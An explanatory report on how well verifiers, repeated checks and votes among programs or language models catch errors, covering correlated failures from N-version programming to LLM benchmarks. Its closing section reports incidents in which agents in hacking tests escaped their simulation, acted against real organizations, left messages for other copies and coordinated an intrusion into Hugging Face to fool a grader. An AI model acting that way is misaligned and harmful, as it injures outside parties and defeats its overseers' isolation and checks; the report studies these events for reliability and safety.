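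| Way of choosing | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| Highest average score from ten scoring models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 |
| Self-verification | 78.1 | 43.1 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

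On two of the four tests, a plain average of ten verifiers' scores did worse than taking the first sample. The verifiers' accuracy differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, and a plain average gives the poor ones as much influence as the good ones.

Weaver gives better verifiers more weight, and it estimates how good they are almost without an answer key. It first turns each verifier's scores into accept or reject and drops the least useful verifiers. It then looks at how often pairs of verifiers agree. Suppose verifier *i* accepts a share τ*ᵢ* of correct answers and a share *fᵢ* of wrong ones. If two verifiers err independently, and a share *p* of all samples is correct, then

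$$\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ both accept}) = p\,\tau_i\tau_j + (1-p)\,f_i f_j$$

The left-hand side comes from counting. Each pair of verifiers gives equations of this kind, so with enough verifiers a computer can find the error rates that fit best. The researchers estimated *p* from known answers to about 1% of the questions.

The equation assumes that verifiers err independently, given whether an answer is right. Two judges that both favour a confident tone will agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, so the method may overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that combining up to 15 verifiers beat the best single one by up to 8.5%, but that the gains shrank as they added more, which they attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

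Weaver's large gain on GPQA may also be hard to reproduce. In Iyengar's GPQA comparison, Weaver's combined score reached only about 43% when applied to samples from an older Llama model and a larger set of GPQA questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting separate weights for easier and harder questions, but they sorted the questions by the ratio of correct to incorrect samples, which a developer without an answer key would not know.

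Running 33 verifiers on every sample takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained one small model to imitate Weaver's combined output. They report that it kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy while cutting the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%. The small model may also reproduce any errors that the verifiers share.

### Checking the same answer several times

A verifier can fail at random too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program. Two tasks involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that didn't sort its output passed on some runs and failed on others. Best-of-n makes this worse because each new sample is another chance for a faulty program to pass by luck. Rerunning the tests on an accepted program is an easy remedy, since a program that passes half the time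 has only a 3% chance of passing five times in a row.

That works only because the outcome changes between runs. Many verifiers accept some wrong answers more readily than others, and Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what follows when an answer must pass *k* checks in a row. Let α be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong answer, which varies from one wrong answer to another. If a share *p*₀ of answers is right beforehand and the checks accept every right answer, the share that is right afterwards is

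$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,E[\alpha^k]}$$

where *E* is the average over wrong answers. As with programs written by separate teams, variation between cases makes joint failures more common than independence would predict. Each check removes the wrong answers that are easy to spot, so the next check faces a group that is better at passing.

The table gives Han's figures for a case in which half the answers are right before checking, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer is 0.3.

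| Checks passed | Share wrong if checks were independent | Share wrong with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

A developer who measured one check and assumed the checks were independent would expect about one accepted answer in 400 to be wrong after five checks, but the actual rate would be about one in 21. If some wrong answers always pass, repeated checking can raise accuracy only up to a limit. When half the answers are right beforehand and one wrong answer in twenty always passes, at most 95% of the accepted answers can be right. In the earlier example, where the second check passed 60% of the first one's false positives, a third check of the same kind would pass at least 60% of the remaining false positives, raising accuracy from 89% to no more than 93%.

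Repeated checks can also do harm. If each check sometimes rejects correct answers, a long series may eliminate nearly all of them and leave the wrong answers that are most likely to pass. Han constructs a case in which a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, yet as the check is repeated, the share of right answers among those that remain rises at first and then falls towards zero. Han derived these results from theory and simulation and did not test them on real verifiers.

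Iyengar tested real judges, but took a majority vote among checks instead of requiring them all to agree. Eight AI judges assessed answers from Llama-3.1-70B, and Iyengar compared a single call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1%, but also accepted 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. Final accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more certain to be accepted.

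On GPQA, the same procedure accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. Final accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Extra checks raise the ceiling on accuracy only when they increase the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for wrong ones. Even on GPQA, always making nine verifier calls was a poor use of computing when each call took as much computing as a new sample.

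Different verifiers usually add more than repeated calls to one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that taking several scores from each verifier, by changing its prompt or temperature, brought modest improvements, but adding other verifiers helped more. Even different judges may overlap heavily. *Checking the Checkers* cites a panel of nine leading judges that was worth about two independent votes.

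### When a model checks its own work

The easiest verifier to obtain is the model that wrote the answer. Han summarizes studies from 2024 in which models asked to review their own reasoning rarely fixed its errors and sometimes made correct answers worse. The studies found that reliable improvement generally needed outside feedback. A 2025 study by Tsui, also cited by Han, tested 14 open models and found that, on average, they missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, although they caught the same errors when somebody else presented them. This suggests that the models often had the knowledge to see the mistakes but failed to apply it to their own text.

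In more recent results, shown in the table of ways to choose among 100 samples, Llama 3.3 70B with self-verification stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the first sample's accuracy on all four tests. A majority vote over the same samples, which needs no checking, did better on every test. Llama 3.3 is not a reasoning model, so the result may not apply to models that are.

Showing a model several of its earlier answers may be more useful than asking it to approve one. In *DynScaling*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) generate half the answers to each question separately. They then join randomly chosen answers and give them to the model as a starting point for the other half. The final answer is chosen by a majority vote over both halves. The method also generates more samples for questions where the answers disagree. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers report consistently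 better results on science and competition mathematics questions than other methods without an outside verifier. Different samples may contain different correct steps, so comparing them can help the model in ways that rechecking one answer would not. But the method will give few extra samples to a question on which the model confidently repeats the same mistake.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits checking between one part that proposes specific errors and another that decides whether each proposed error is real. The researchers increased the number of times the second part judged each error from 1 to 30. They note that, in theory, repeating the judgment only makes the estimate of its verdict more accurate, so performance levels off once there are enough repeats. Repeats can't help with errors that the first part never proposes.

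### New information and repeated opinions

A check is most valuable when it uses information that did not go into the answer, such as a program's output, a document or a measurement. On the eviction question, checking from memory would probably confirm the wrong answer, while one search of the current statute could correct it.

Tools can supply such information even to weak models. *T1* (2025) uses tools to filter out wrong answers from small language models before choosing among the rest. The paper proves, for a simplified case with two equally likely answers, that best-of-n becomes more accurate when the verifier rejects more wrong answers. The proof does not guarantee that a given tool will reject more of them, so a developer still has to measure how many it catches.

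Running tests may not add enough new information to catch a mistake when the same model wrote both the program and the tests. Suppose a company asks for a program that counts business days, and the model wrongly assumes that Saturdays are included. It may make the same assumption in the tests. Running them will still reveal a crash or an arithmetic error, because running the program shows what it actually does, but it won't reveal the misunderstanding, because the expected results came from the same assumption. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open how their results would change with model-written tests. They expect that model-written tests could reject more correct programs and widen the gap between weak and strong models.

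*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, describes a similar limit in mathematical work. Its author had OpenAI's Codex attack proposed results and treated each objection as a lead for a person to check. Surviving results had withstood only the attacks Codex tried, and a false lemma that both the proposer and the checker accepted would have gone unnoticed. Some numerical checks also used a single random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random draws. Repeating those checks with other seeds would test the claim on new draws, but asking Codex to reread the same output would not.

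## Comparing separately built programs and models on the same inputs

A model that misreads a specification may repeat the mistake in its tests and reviews. A separate team or another company's model might read the specification correctly. To measure how often separately built programs or models fail together, researchers run them on the same inputs and count the inputs on which more than one fails.

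### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to work separately and write a program to the same specification. The program had to check fifteen conditions in simulated radar echoes, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers drew a different 200 for each program so that the acceptance test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

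They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

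The published counts imply that two randomly chosen programs both failed on about 13 inputs in a million, roughly 36 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Yet the average correlation between two programs' failures was only about 0.02, lower than the 0.09 in the reactor example.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For instance, several students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed, but the first program failed whenever the second did.

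Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in theory but unreliable at the limited precision the programs used. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson suggested that programs share faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's model. They added that compilers and tests may catch the slips that only one person makes but leave the misunderstandings that many people share. Similar teaching is a less likely cause, since the shared faults they examined all involved programs from both universities. They also doubted that the specification caused the faults, because an earlier project had used it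 and exposed its ambiguities.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the study. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) describes a method in which developers follow rules that keep the teams isolated and require them to work differently. He argued that the experiment had instead measured a casual classroom process. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the method as he had published it, and that their programs failed less often than any for which his group had reported failure rates.

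The critics pointed to a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a vote compares outputs, not faults. Some of their own programs had failed on the same inputs because of mistakes in unrelated parts of the code. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the teams had little room to differ.

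Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as having failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their outputs differed. One critic also objected that only matching wrong outputs should count, since versions that fail in different ways cannot form a majority. The right definition depends on what the system can do when its versions disagree. In the Airbus A310, the system that controls the slats and flaps disconnects if its two programs differ by too much, and the crew can still land safely using backup procedures, so the system only needs to detect the disagreement. A system that must keep producing correct outputs has failed whether or not the wrong outputs match. Likewise, a split vote among AI models is harmless if a person can take over, but otherwise it is useless.

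A NASA-led team from several universities then ran a similar test on 20 programs and also rejected independence. The team later described the work in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Knight and John Kelly, who had been one of the critics, both co-wrote the paper, so the finding did not come only from people who had disputed Avizienis's claims.

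### What a vote among versions was still worth

Voting may still be useful even if programs do not fail independently. The table gives failure rates from Knight and Leveson's reply, which compares their experiment with NASA's and with an earlier one by Kelly.

| Experiment | Programs | Inputs | Average program fails | Vote of three programs fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
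| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 27% | 20% |

Based on the unrounded counts, a vote of three randomly chosen programs in the first experiment failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Voting improved NASA's programs by a factor of about 30 and Kelly's by only about a quarter, though Kelly's inputs may have included a high share of difficult cases.

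Because of these results, *Reasoning about the Reliability*, a later analysis of systems with two separate channels, calls the prevailing negative view of design diversity "somewhat unfair". It notes that the average benefit can be considerable, even though nobody can calculate it by multiplying the programs' failure rates. The average is also a poor guide to any particular set of programs. A customer who owned one of the six programs that never failed would have gained nothing from voting, and could have been worse off whenever two other programs outvoted it. But identifying those six took a million test cases and a trusted reference program.

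The lack of a dependable calculation matters most for systems that must almost never fail. Aviation regulators interpret "extremely improbable" as no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately built programs fail independently at that level. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so engineers could not run two programs long enough to measure how often they fail together.

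### The same specification given to coding agents

Dozens of versions of a program were expensive to write by hand, but coding agents can now write them cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Twenty-one programs failed the acceptance test, and the agents had no chance to repair them.

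Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates how many coincident failures there would have been over a million inputs if the programs failed independently. The prediction is 6 for both Pascal and Rust, but the actual numbers were 426 and 424. The Python programs failed more often individually, so the prediction is 57, but the actual number was also 424. Individual failure rates look much lower than those of the 1986 programs, but the author warns against concluding that the agents are better than human programmers, because later experiments with people also had lower failure rates than the original.

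The three totals are nearly equal, which suggests that one misunderstanding caused most of the joint failures in all three languages, although the totals alone don't show that the programs failed on the same inputs. If one misunderstanding was responsible, asking for a different programming language did not prevent it. The experiment covers only one problem, whose specification Knight and Leveson published in 1986, so the models may have seen it, or programs written from it, during training. The experiment also doesn't show how much the shared specification contributed to the joint failures. Testing that would require several separately written specifications for the same task.

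A developer also can't tell whether programs will fail independently from how different they look, because two programs with different structures can still mishandle the same leap year. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that most research on AI-written code has measured whether programs work and how much their text or behaviour varies.

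### How often models give the same wrong answer

With benchmarks, researchers can compare far more models than the number of programmers they could hire. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. It leaves out correct answers because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

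| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, usually 10 | 4 |
| Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Actual average agreement | 42% | 60% |

The difference between 42% and 60% comes largely from the number of options. Agreement exceeded chance by 34% of the maximum possible amount on Hugging Face and by 40% of it on Helm. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than expected by chance.

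The researchers then estimated which shared characteristics were associated with higher agreement. On Hugging Face, models from the same developer agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their joint errors, and models with the same basic architecture agreed on 7.6 points more. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, models from the same developer agreed on only 2.2 points more.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes even after the researchers controlled for these characteristics. Their estimates imply that on Helm, when both models are wrong, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would choose the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the difference is about 5 points. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also describes a concurrent 2025 study by Goel and colleagues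 that reached the same conclusion with a different measure. That measure adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities a model assigns to all the options instead of only its final choice.

Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that two models will make different mistakes. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. For comparison, two models in Meta's Llama family, one of which could also read images, agreed on 97%.

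### What shared errors do to AI judges and hiring

Developers often use one model to grade another. The leaderboard study simulated this by using the judge model's answers as the answer key. The judge then accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it got wrong.

Suppose a judge gets 80 questions out of 100 right and grades other models by whether their answers match its own. A weaker model gets 70 of those 80 right and misses everything else. Both are wrong on 20 questions, and if their answers match on 12 of them, the judge gives the weaker model 82 instead of 70. A stronger model gets the same 80 right and ten more. It and the judge are both wrong on only ten questions, and if their answers match on six, the judge gives the stronger model 86 instead of 90. The judge's scores for the two models are then four points apart, when the real gap is 20.

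The Helm results followed this pattern. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues likewise found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves. To correct for this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring each judge's error on each model using some questions with known answers.

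Having several employers to apply to gives job applicants a kind of redundancy. If one firm wrongly rejects someone, another may not. In the same study, the researchers had 20 models rate résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

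That comparison with random rankings overstates the effect of shared errors, because twenty careful recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. But applying to more firms would not much help an applicant whom the models underrate for the same reason.

### When the best model loses the vote

The Colombian law benchmark is a useful test of voting because it includes fairly recent models from many companies. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* concludes that majority voting does not help.

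That conclusion depends on what the vote is compared with. The 15 models averaged about 74.6% individually, and the vote beat 11 of them, so a lawyer who picked a model at random would usually do worse than the vote. A lawyer who knew which model was best would do better to use it alone. The best model, Gemini, led each of the others by a statistically significant margin, so a trial on similar questions would probably have identified it. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest.

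At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so if fifteen people guessed at random, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that the group collectively "knows" the answers. A high figure indicates knowledge only if it clearly exceeds what guessing would produce.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) examined how closely related models can dominate a vote. It combined answers from 17 models to questions about images. The models came from eight families (groups with a common architecture and training method), and five were versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL. On VQAv2, a set of 20,001 questions about photographs, a vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.7%. The best single model scored 86.3%, and always picking the best answer any model gave would have scored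 95.1%.

The gain of 0.4 points is the net result of two larger effects that nearly cancel. On 7.1% of the questions, the best model was wrong but at least one other model was right, and the vote recovered about three in ten of these, which raised the score by about 2.2 points. On another 2.5%, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, which lowered the score by about 2.0 points. The vote scored 0% on this second group because of how the study defined it, although Bugaud describes the result as a collapse. On GQA, a second set of image questions, the weighted vote scored 64.0%, below the best model's 64.3%.

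Models in the same family had an average error correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for models in different families. Using the squares of the correlations, Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters on VQAv2. The formula given earlier for the effective number of votes uses the correlations themselves and gives about 1.7. It also gives about 1.7 for one model from each of the eight families, so the other nine models added almost nothing by this measure.

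### Choosing and weighting the members

One remedy is to combine the answers within each family first, then take a vote across families. On the VQAv2 questions where the majority had outvoted the best model, this raised accuracy from 0% to 26%. But it gave weak families more influence, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on the much larger group of questions that the best model and the majority had both got right. The published figures imply a net loss of about 0.1 points compared with the ordinary weighted vote.

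Bugaud did better with a softer correction, in which the weight of a model in family *f* is

$$\frac{w\,q_f}{n_f^{\,0.4}}$$

Here *w* is the model's usual weight based on its accuracy, *q*<sub>f</sub> is the accuracy of the family's best member, and *n*<sub>f</sub> is the number of models in the family. Before the adjustment for quality, a family of five has the influence of about 2.6 models. This method scored 0.17 to 0.31 points higher than the ordinary weighted vote on three sets of image questions.

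A program trained to score each candidate answer gained more. It used features such as how many models and how many families supported the answer, and whether the best model did. On GQA it reached 66.5%, more than two points above the best single model. On the other two sets it gained 0.6 to 0.7 points over the weighted vote. Such a program can learn when to choose a minority answer, but like the ranking program for repeated samples, it has to be trained on questions with known answers.

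A developer can also choose which models vote. Turkmen and colleagues compared choosing the most accurate models with their own method, which adds whichever model contributes the most new information. On the medical statements, their method's lowest error rate was 16.3%, with five models, while the lowest for groups chosen by accuracy was 17.0%. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, groups of six had error rates of 14.1% with their method and 14.9% when chosen by accuracy.

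In one medical run, the method began with OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing by accuracy alone would have made the first four all OpenAI models. The hidden scores in the researchers' statistical model correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families, so the non-OpenAI models added more new information despite being less accurate.

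Turkmen and colleagues also tried a standard method that penalizes models for giving similar answers, but it worked badly. The second model it added was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 66% accuracy, and the error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. A model that is often wrong will disagree with good models, but much of that disagreement is noise.

In the run described above, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the medical statements, and the best selection of five models reduced that by well under one percentage point. Many users would gain more by spending the money on a better single model or on looking up the answer.

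A larger test at the retailer Walmart shows that a vote among models can beat the best single model when the models work in different ways. In *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce*, Rokon, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained models to rate pairs, such as a search query and a product, as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. They combined three models of two kinds. Language models like Llama read text from left to right, while cross-encoders such as ModernBERT let every word in one part of the pair interact with every word in the other. The three models voted on each rating, and if all three disagreed, the system chose the rating with the highest average probability.

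The vote was right on 89.96% of 453,000 test pairs, 0.70 percentage points more than the best single model, or about 3,200 more correct ratings. Llama and ModernBERT disagreed on 14.2% of the pairs overall. They disagreed on 26.8% when matching queries to product types, a relatively abstract task, but on only 4.1% when comparing one advertised product with another.

The models' design also affected the result. Another three-model vote scored 88.04% using models that were told which of six tasks to do by a line of text. In the better system, each model had separate final layers for each task. Rokon and colleagues attribute the higher score to greater diversity in the models' errors, but the change also affected the individual models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

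### Tempting options and faulty answer keys

Some of the agreement between models comes from the tests, because some wrong options in multiple-choice questions are more plausible than others. If a question has three wrong options and one is absurd, two models that choose at random between the other two will agree half the time when both are wrong, not one-third of the time. The leaderboards' chance-agreement figures assume that every wrong option is equally attractive, so they are too low whenever some are more tempting.

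Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, shows that a model can strongly prefer particular wrong answers. He took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages they referred to, and asked GPT-4o each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three questions it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too and showed it only the options, it still had strong preferences, sometimes for the same option as before and sometimes for another.

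Why models share a wrong answer matters little to someone using a vote to answer multiple-choice questions, since the vote returns that answer either way. The cause matters when someone applies the results to other work. Models writing a legal opinion don't have three tempting options in front of them, so they may make the same mistake less often, though they may still share some. Programs written from one specification failed together without any options to choose from, and *Consensus is Not Verification* reports that models gave matching wrong answers to mathematics problems that allowed almost any number.

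A faulty answer key can also make correct answers look like shared mistakes. Bradley examined the results of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, many with ten options. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option. Six of those seven questions had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option.

Bradley calls such cases exceptional. On the other questions that every model got wrong, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer varied widely, from about a quarter upwards. Faulty answer keys cannot explain the agreement across the whole test either. All 666 pairs of models matched on wrong answers more often than they would have by choosing at random, and each pair had at least 994 questions that both models got wrong.

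Faulty answer keys could still distort comparisons between weak and strong models. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has the wrong option marked as correct on 30 of them. If a model scores 50%, at most 30 of its 500 apparent errors can come from the faulty key. If it scores 95%, up to 30 of its 50 apparent errors can. Two models with those 30 apparent errors would agree on them because both were right. Some of the increase in agreement among more accurate models may therefore come from mistakes in the tests, though neither leaderboard result shows how much.

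The Colombian benchmark gives a rough idea of how many voting errors unfair questions could explain. The vote among its 15 models was wrong on about 48 of 305 questions. On 27 of those, at most three models were right. The ten hardest questions included two that referred to a government resolution the models had not been given, one about a court ruling issued after their training, and one with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Even if all 27 were unfair, about 21 errors would remain on questions that at least four models answered correctly.

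A developer measuring how far models' errors overlap should therefore have an expert review the questions that nearly all the models get wrong according to the answer key. If the key is wrong, correcting it will raise the models' accuracy and lower the measured correlation between their errors. If the key is right, adding more of the same models to the vote is unlikely to fix the error.

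## What reports on deployed agents add

In most of the experiments described so far, a wrong answer did no harm until somebody used it. Agents can send messages, change files and spend money while they are still working, so comparing their finished results may come too late to prevent harm. Two incidents in July 2026 give some evidence of what happens when many copies of a model act at once. Both occurred during tests of hacking ability, not in ordinary use of a product.

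### Copies that vote and copies that act

Suppose an agent that handles customer accounts has a 5% chance of doing something harmful, such as sending private records to the wrong person. A company could have five copies each propose an action and carry out only the one that most of them choose. If the copies err independently, three or more will propose the harmful action 0.12% of the time. If the company instead lets all five act, at least one will do harm 22.6% of the time.

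In general, if each of *n* independent runs has a probability *p* of doing harm,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one harmful run}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An agent that does harm in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once in 100 runs. To keep the chance of any harm below 5% over a million runs, a developer would need an agent that does harm less than about once in 20 million runs. Coverage in best-of-n, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct, grows in the same way.

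Correlation between the copies affects the two cases differently. If the five copies always make the same choice, a vote among them gives no protection, and the chance of harm goes back up to 5%. If all five act, the chance of harm is also 5%, which is lower than for independent copies, but all five then do the harm together. When every copy acts, the average number of harmful runs is *np* whether or not their errors are correlated, and the chance of at least one harmful run never exceeds *np*.

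Some coding tools start several attempts at a task, or send it to several models, and let the user keep the best result. This works like a vote taken before acting only if the attempts can't affect anything outside their own workspaces. To measure the gain in reliability, the tool's maker would have to compare the chosen result with a single attempt on the same tasks, and also account for what the discarded attempts did.

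### One challenge, 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had agents from seven models attempt a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

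Ten of the 122 runs included an unsanctioned action, a rate of 8.2%. If runs were independent and all had that rate, a set of ten runs would have about a 57% chance of including at least one such action. But the rate differed greatly between models. Nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other five models had none in 44 runs. The table applies the formula to each rate.

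| Number of runs | All seven models (10 of 122) | Mythos 5 (9 of 43) | GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| 3 | 23% | 51% | 8% |
| 10 | 57% | 90% | 25% |

If the other five models' true rate of unsanctioned actions is zero, someone who picked one of the 122 runs at random and then ran its model ten times would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one such action, rather than 57%. The average number of affected runs would be the same, but they would be concentrated in the models most prone to these actions.

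The figures for single models are also uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol took an unsanctioned action in one of 35 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its rate of below 0.1% to about 15%. The chance of at least one unsanctioned action in ten runs could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 80%.

The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. Correcting the prompt might lower the rate but would not fully solve the problem, because agents in some other runs went outside the task's limits even when they had everything they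 needed to solve it properly.

The 8.2% figure can't be used as a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had removed the filters, opened the internet and not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI also disclosed this evaluation because something had gone wrong in it. If nine other evaluations of the same size had contained no such actions, the overall rate would be 0.8%, and the chance of at least one such action in ten runs would be about 8%.

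AISI did not test whether a vote would have stopped the agents. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 can't be used to estimate this, because it applies to whole runs and a vote would have to take place before each risky action. Copies shown the same faulty prompt and history might well have approved the action. In the most serious case, a maintainer of the targeted software rejected a malicious change and AISI's security monitoring detected unusual network traffic, both without relying on another copy of the model to recognize the problem.

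### When copies can talk to each other

The larger incident began when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and a group of them went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

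They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board around the start of the attack, and had been for at least four hours, soon joined it. Most of the 500 agents on the board that didn't join were outside this group, and many had probably stopped running before the attack began, so it would be a mistake to conclude that these 500 refused. Tens of thousands of other agents never found the board and so were not invited to join. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out entirely.

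Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent confirmed that a technique worked. Communication can therefore let every agent repeat one agent's rare success. If each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of discovering a technique, on average one of 500 isolated agents will have it. If the agents share their results, there is a 63% chance that all 500 will have it.

A majority vote during the attack would almost certainly have approved it. A vote before the technique was confirmed might have rejected it, since few agents were taking part, but many may have held back only because they had no method yet. Once hundreds of agents have read the same messages, their votes may be equivalent to very few independent ones.

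The agents also had a common goal. In ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular software flaw, but in some tasks the flaw cannot be used that way. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the others. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not check the labels closely. The counts suggest that most agents joined because the attack suited a goal they already had, though they would not have known about it without the board.

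Some agents also directed others. One assigned work to hundreds of agents, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks traceable to it. One agent gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

### A mistake that a thousand copies shared

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden data without using the flaw. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the grader would read their transcripts and reject data obtained this way. Much of their work over the following days, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

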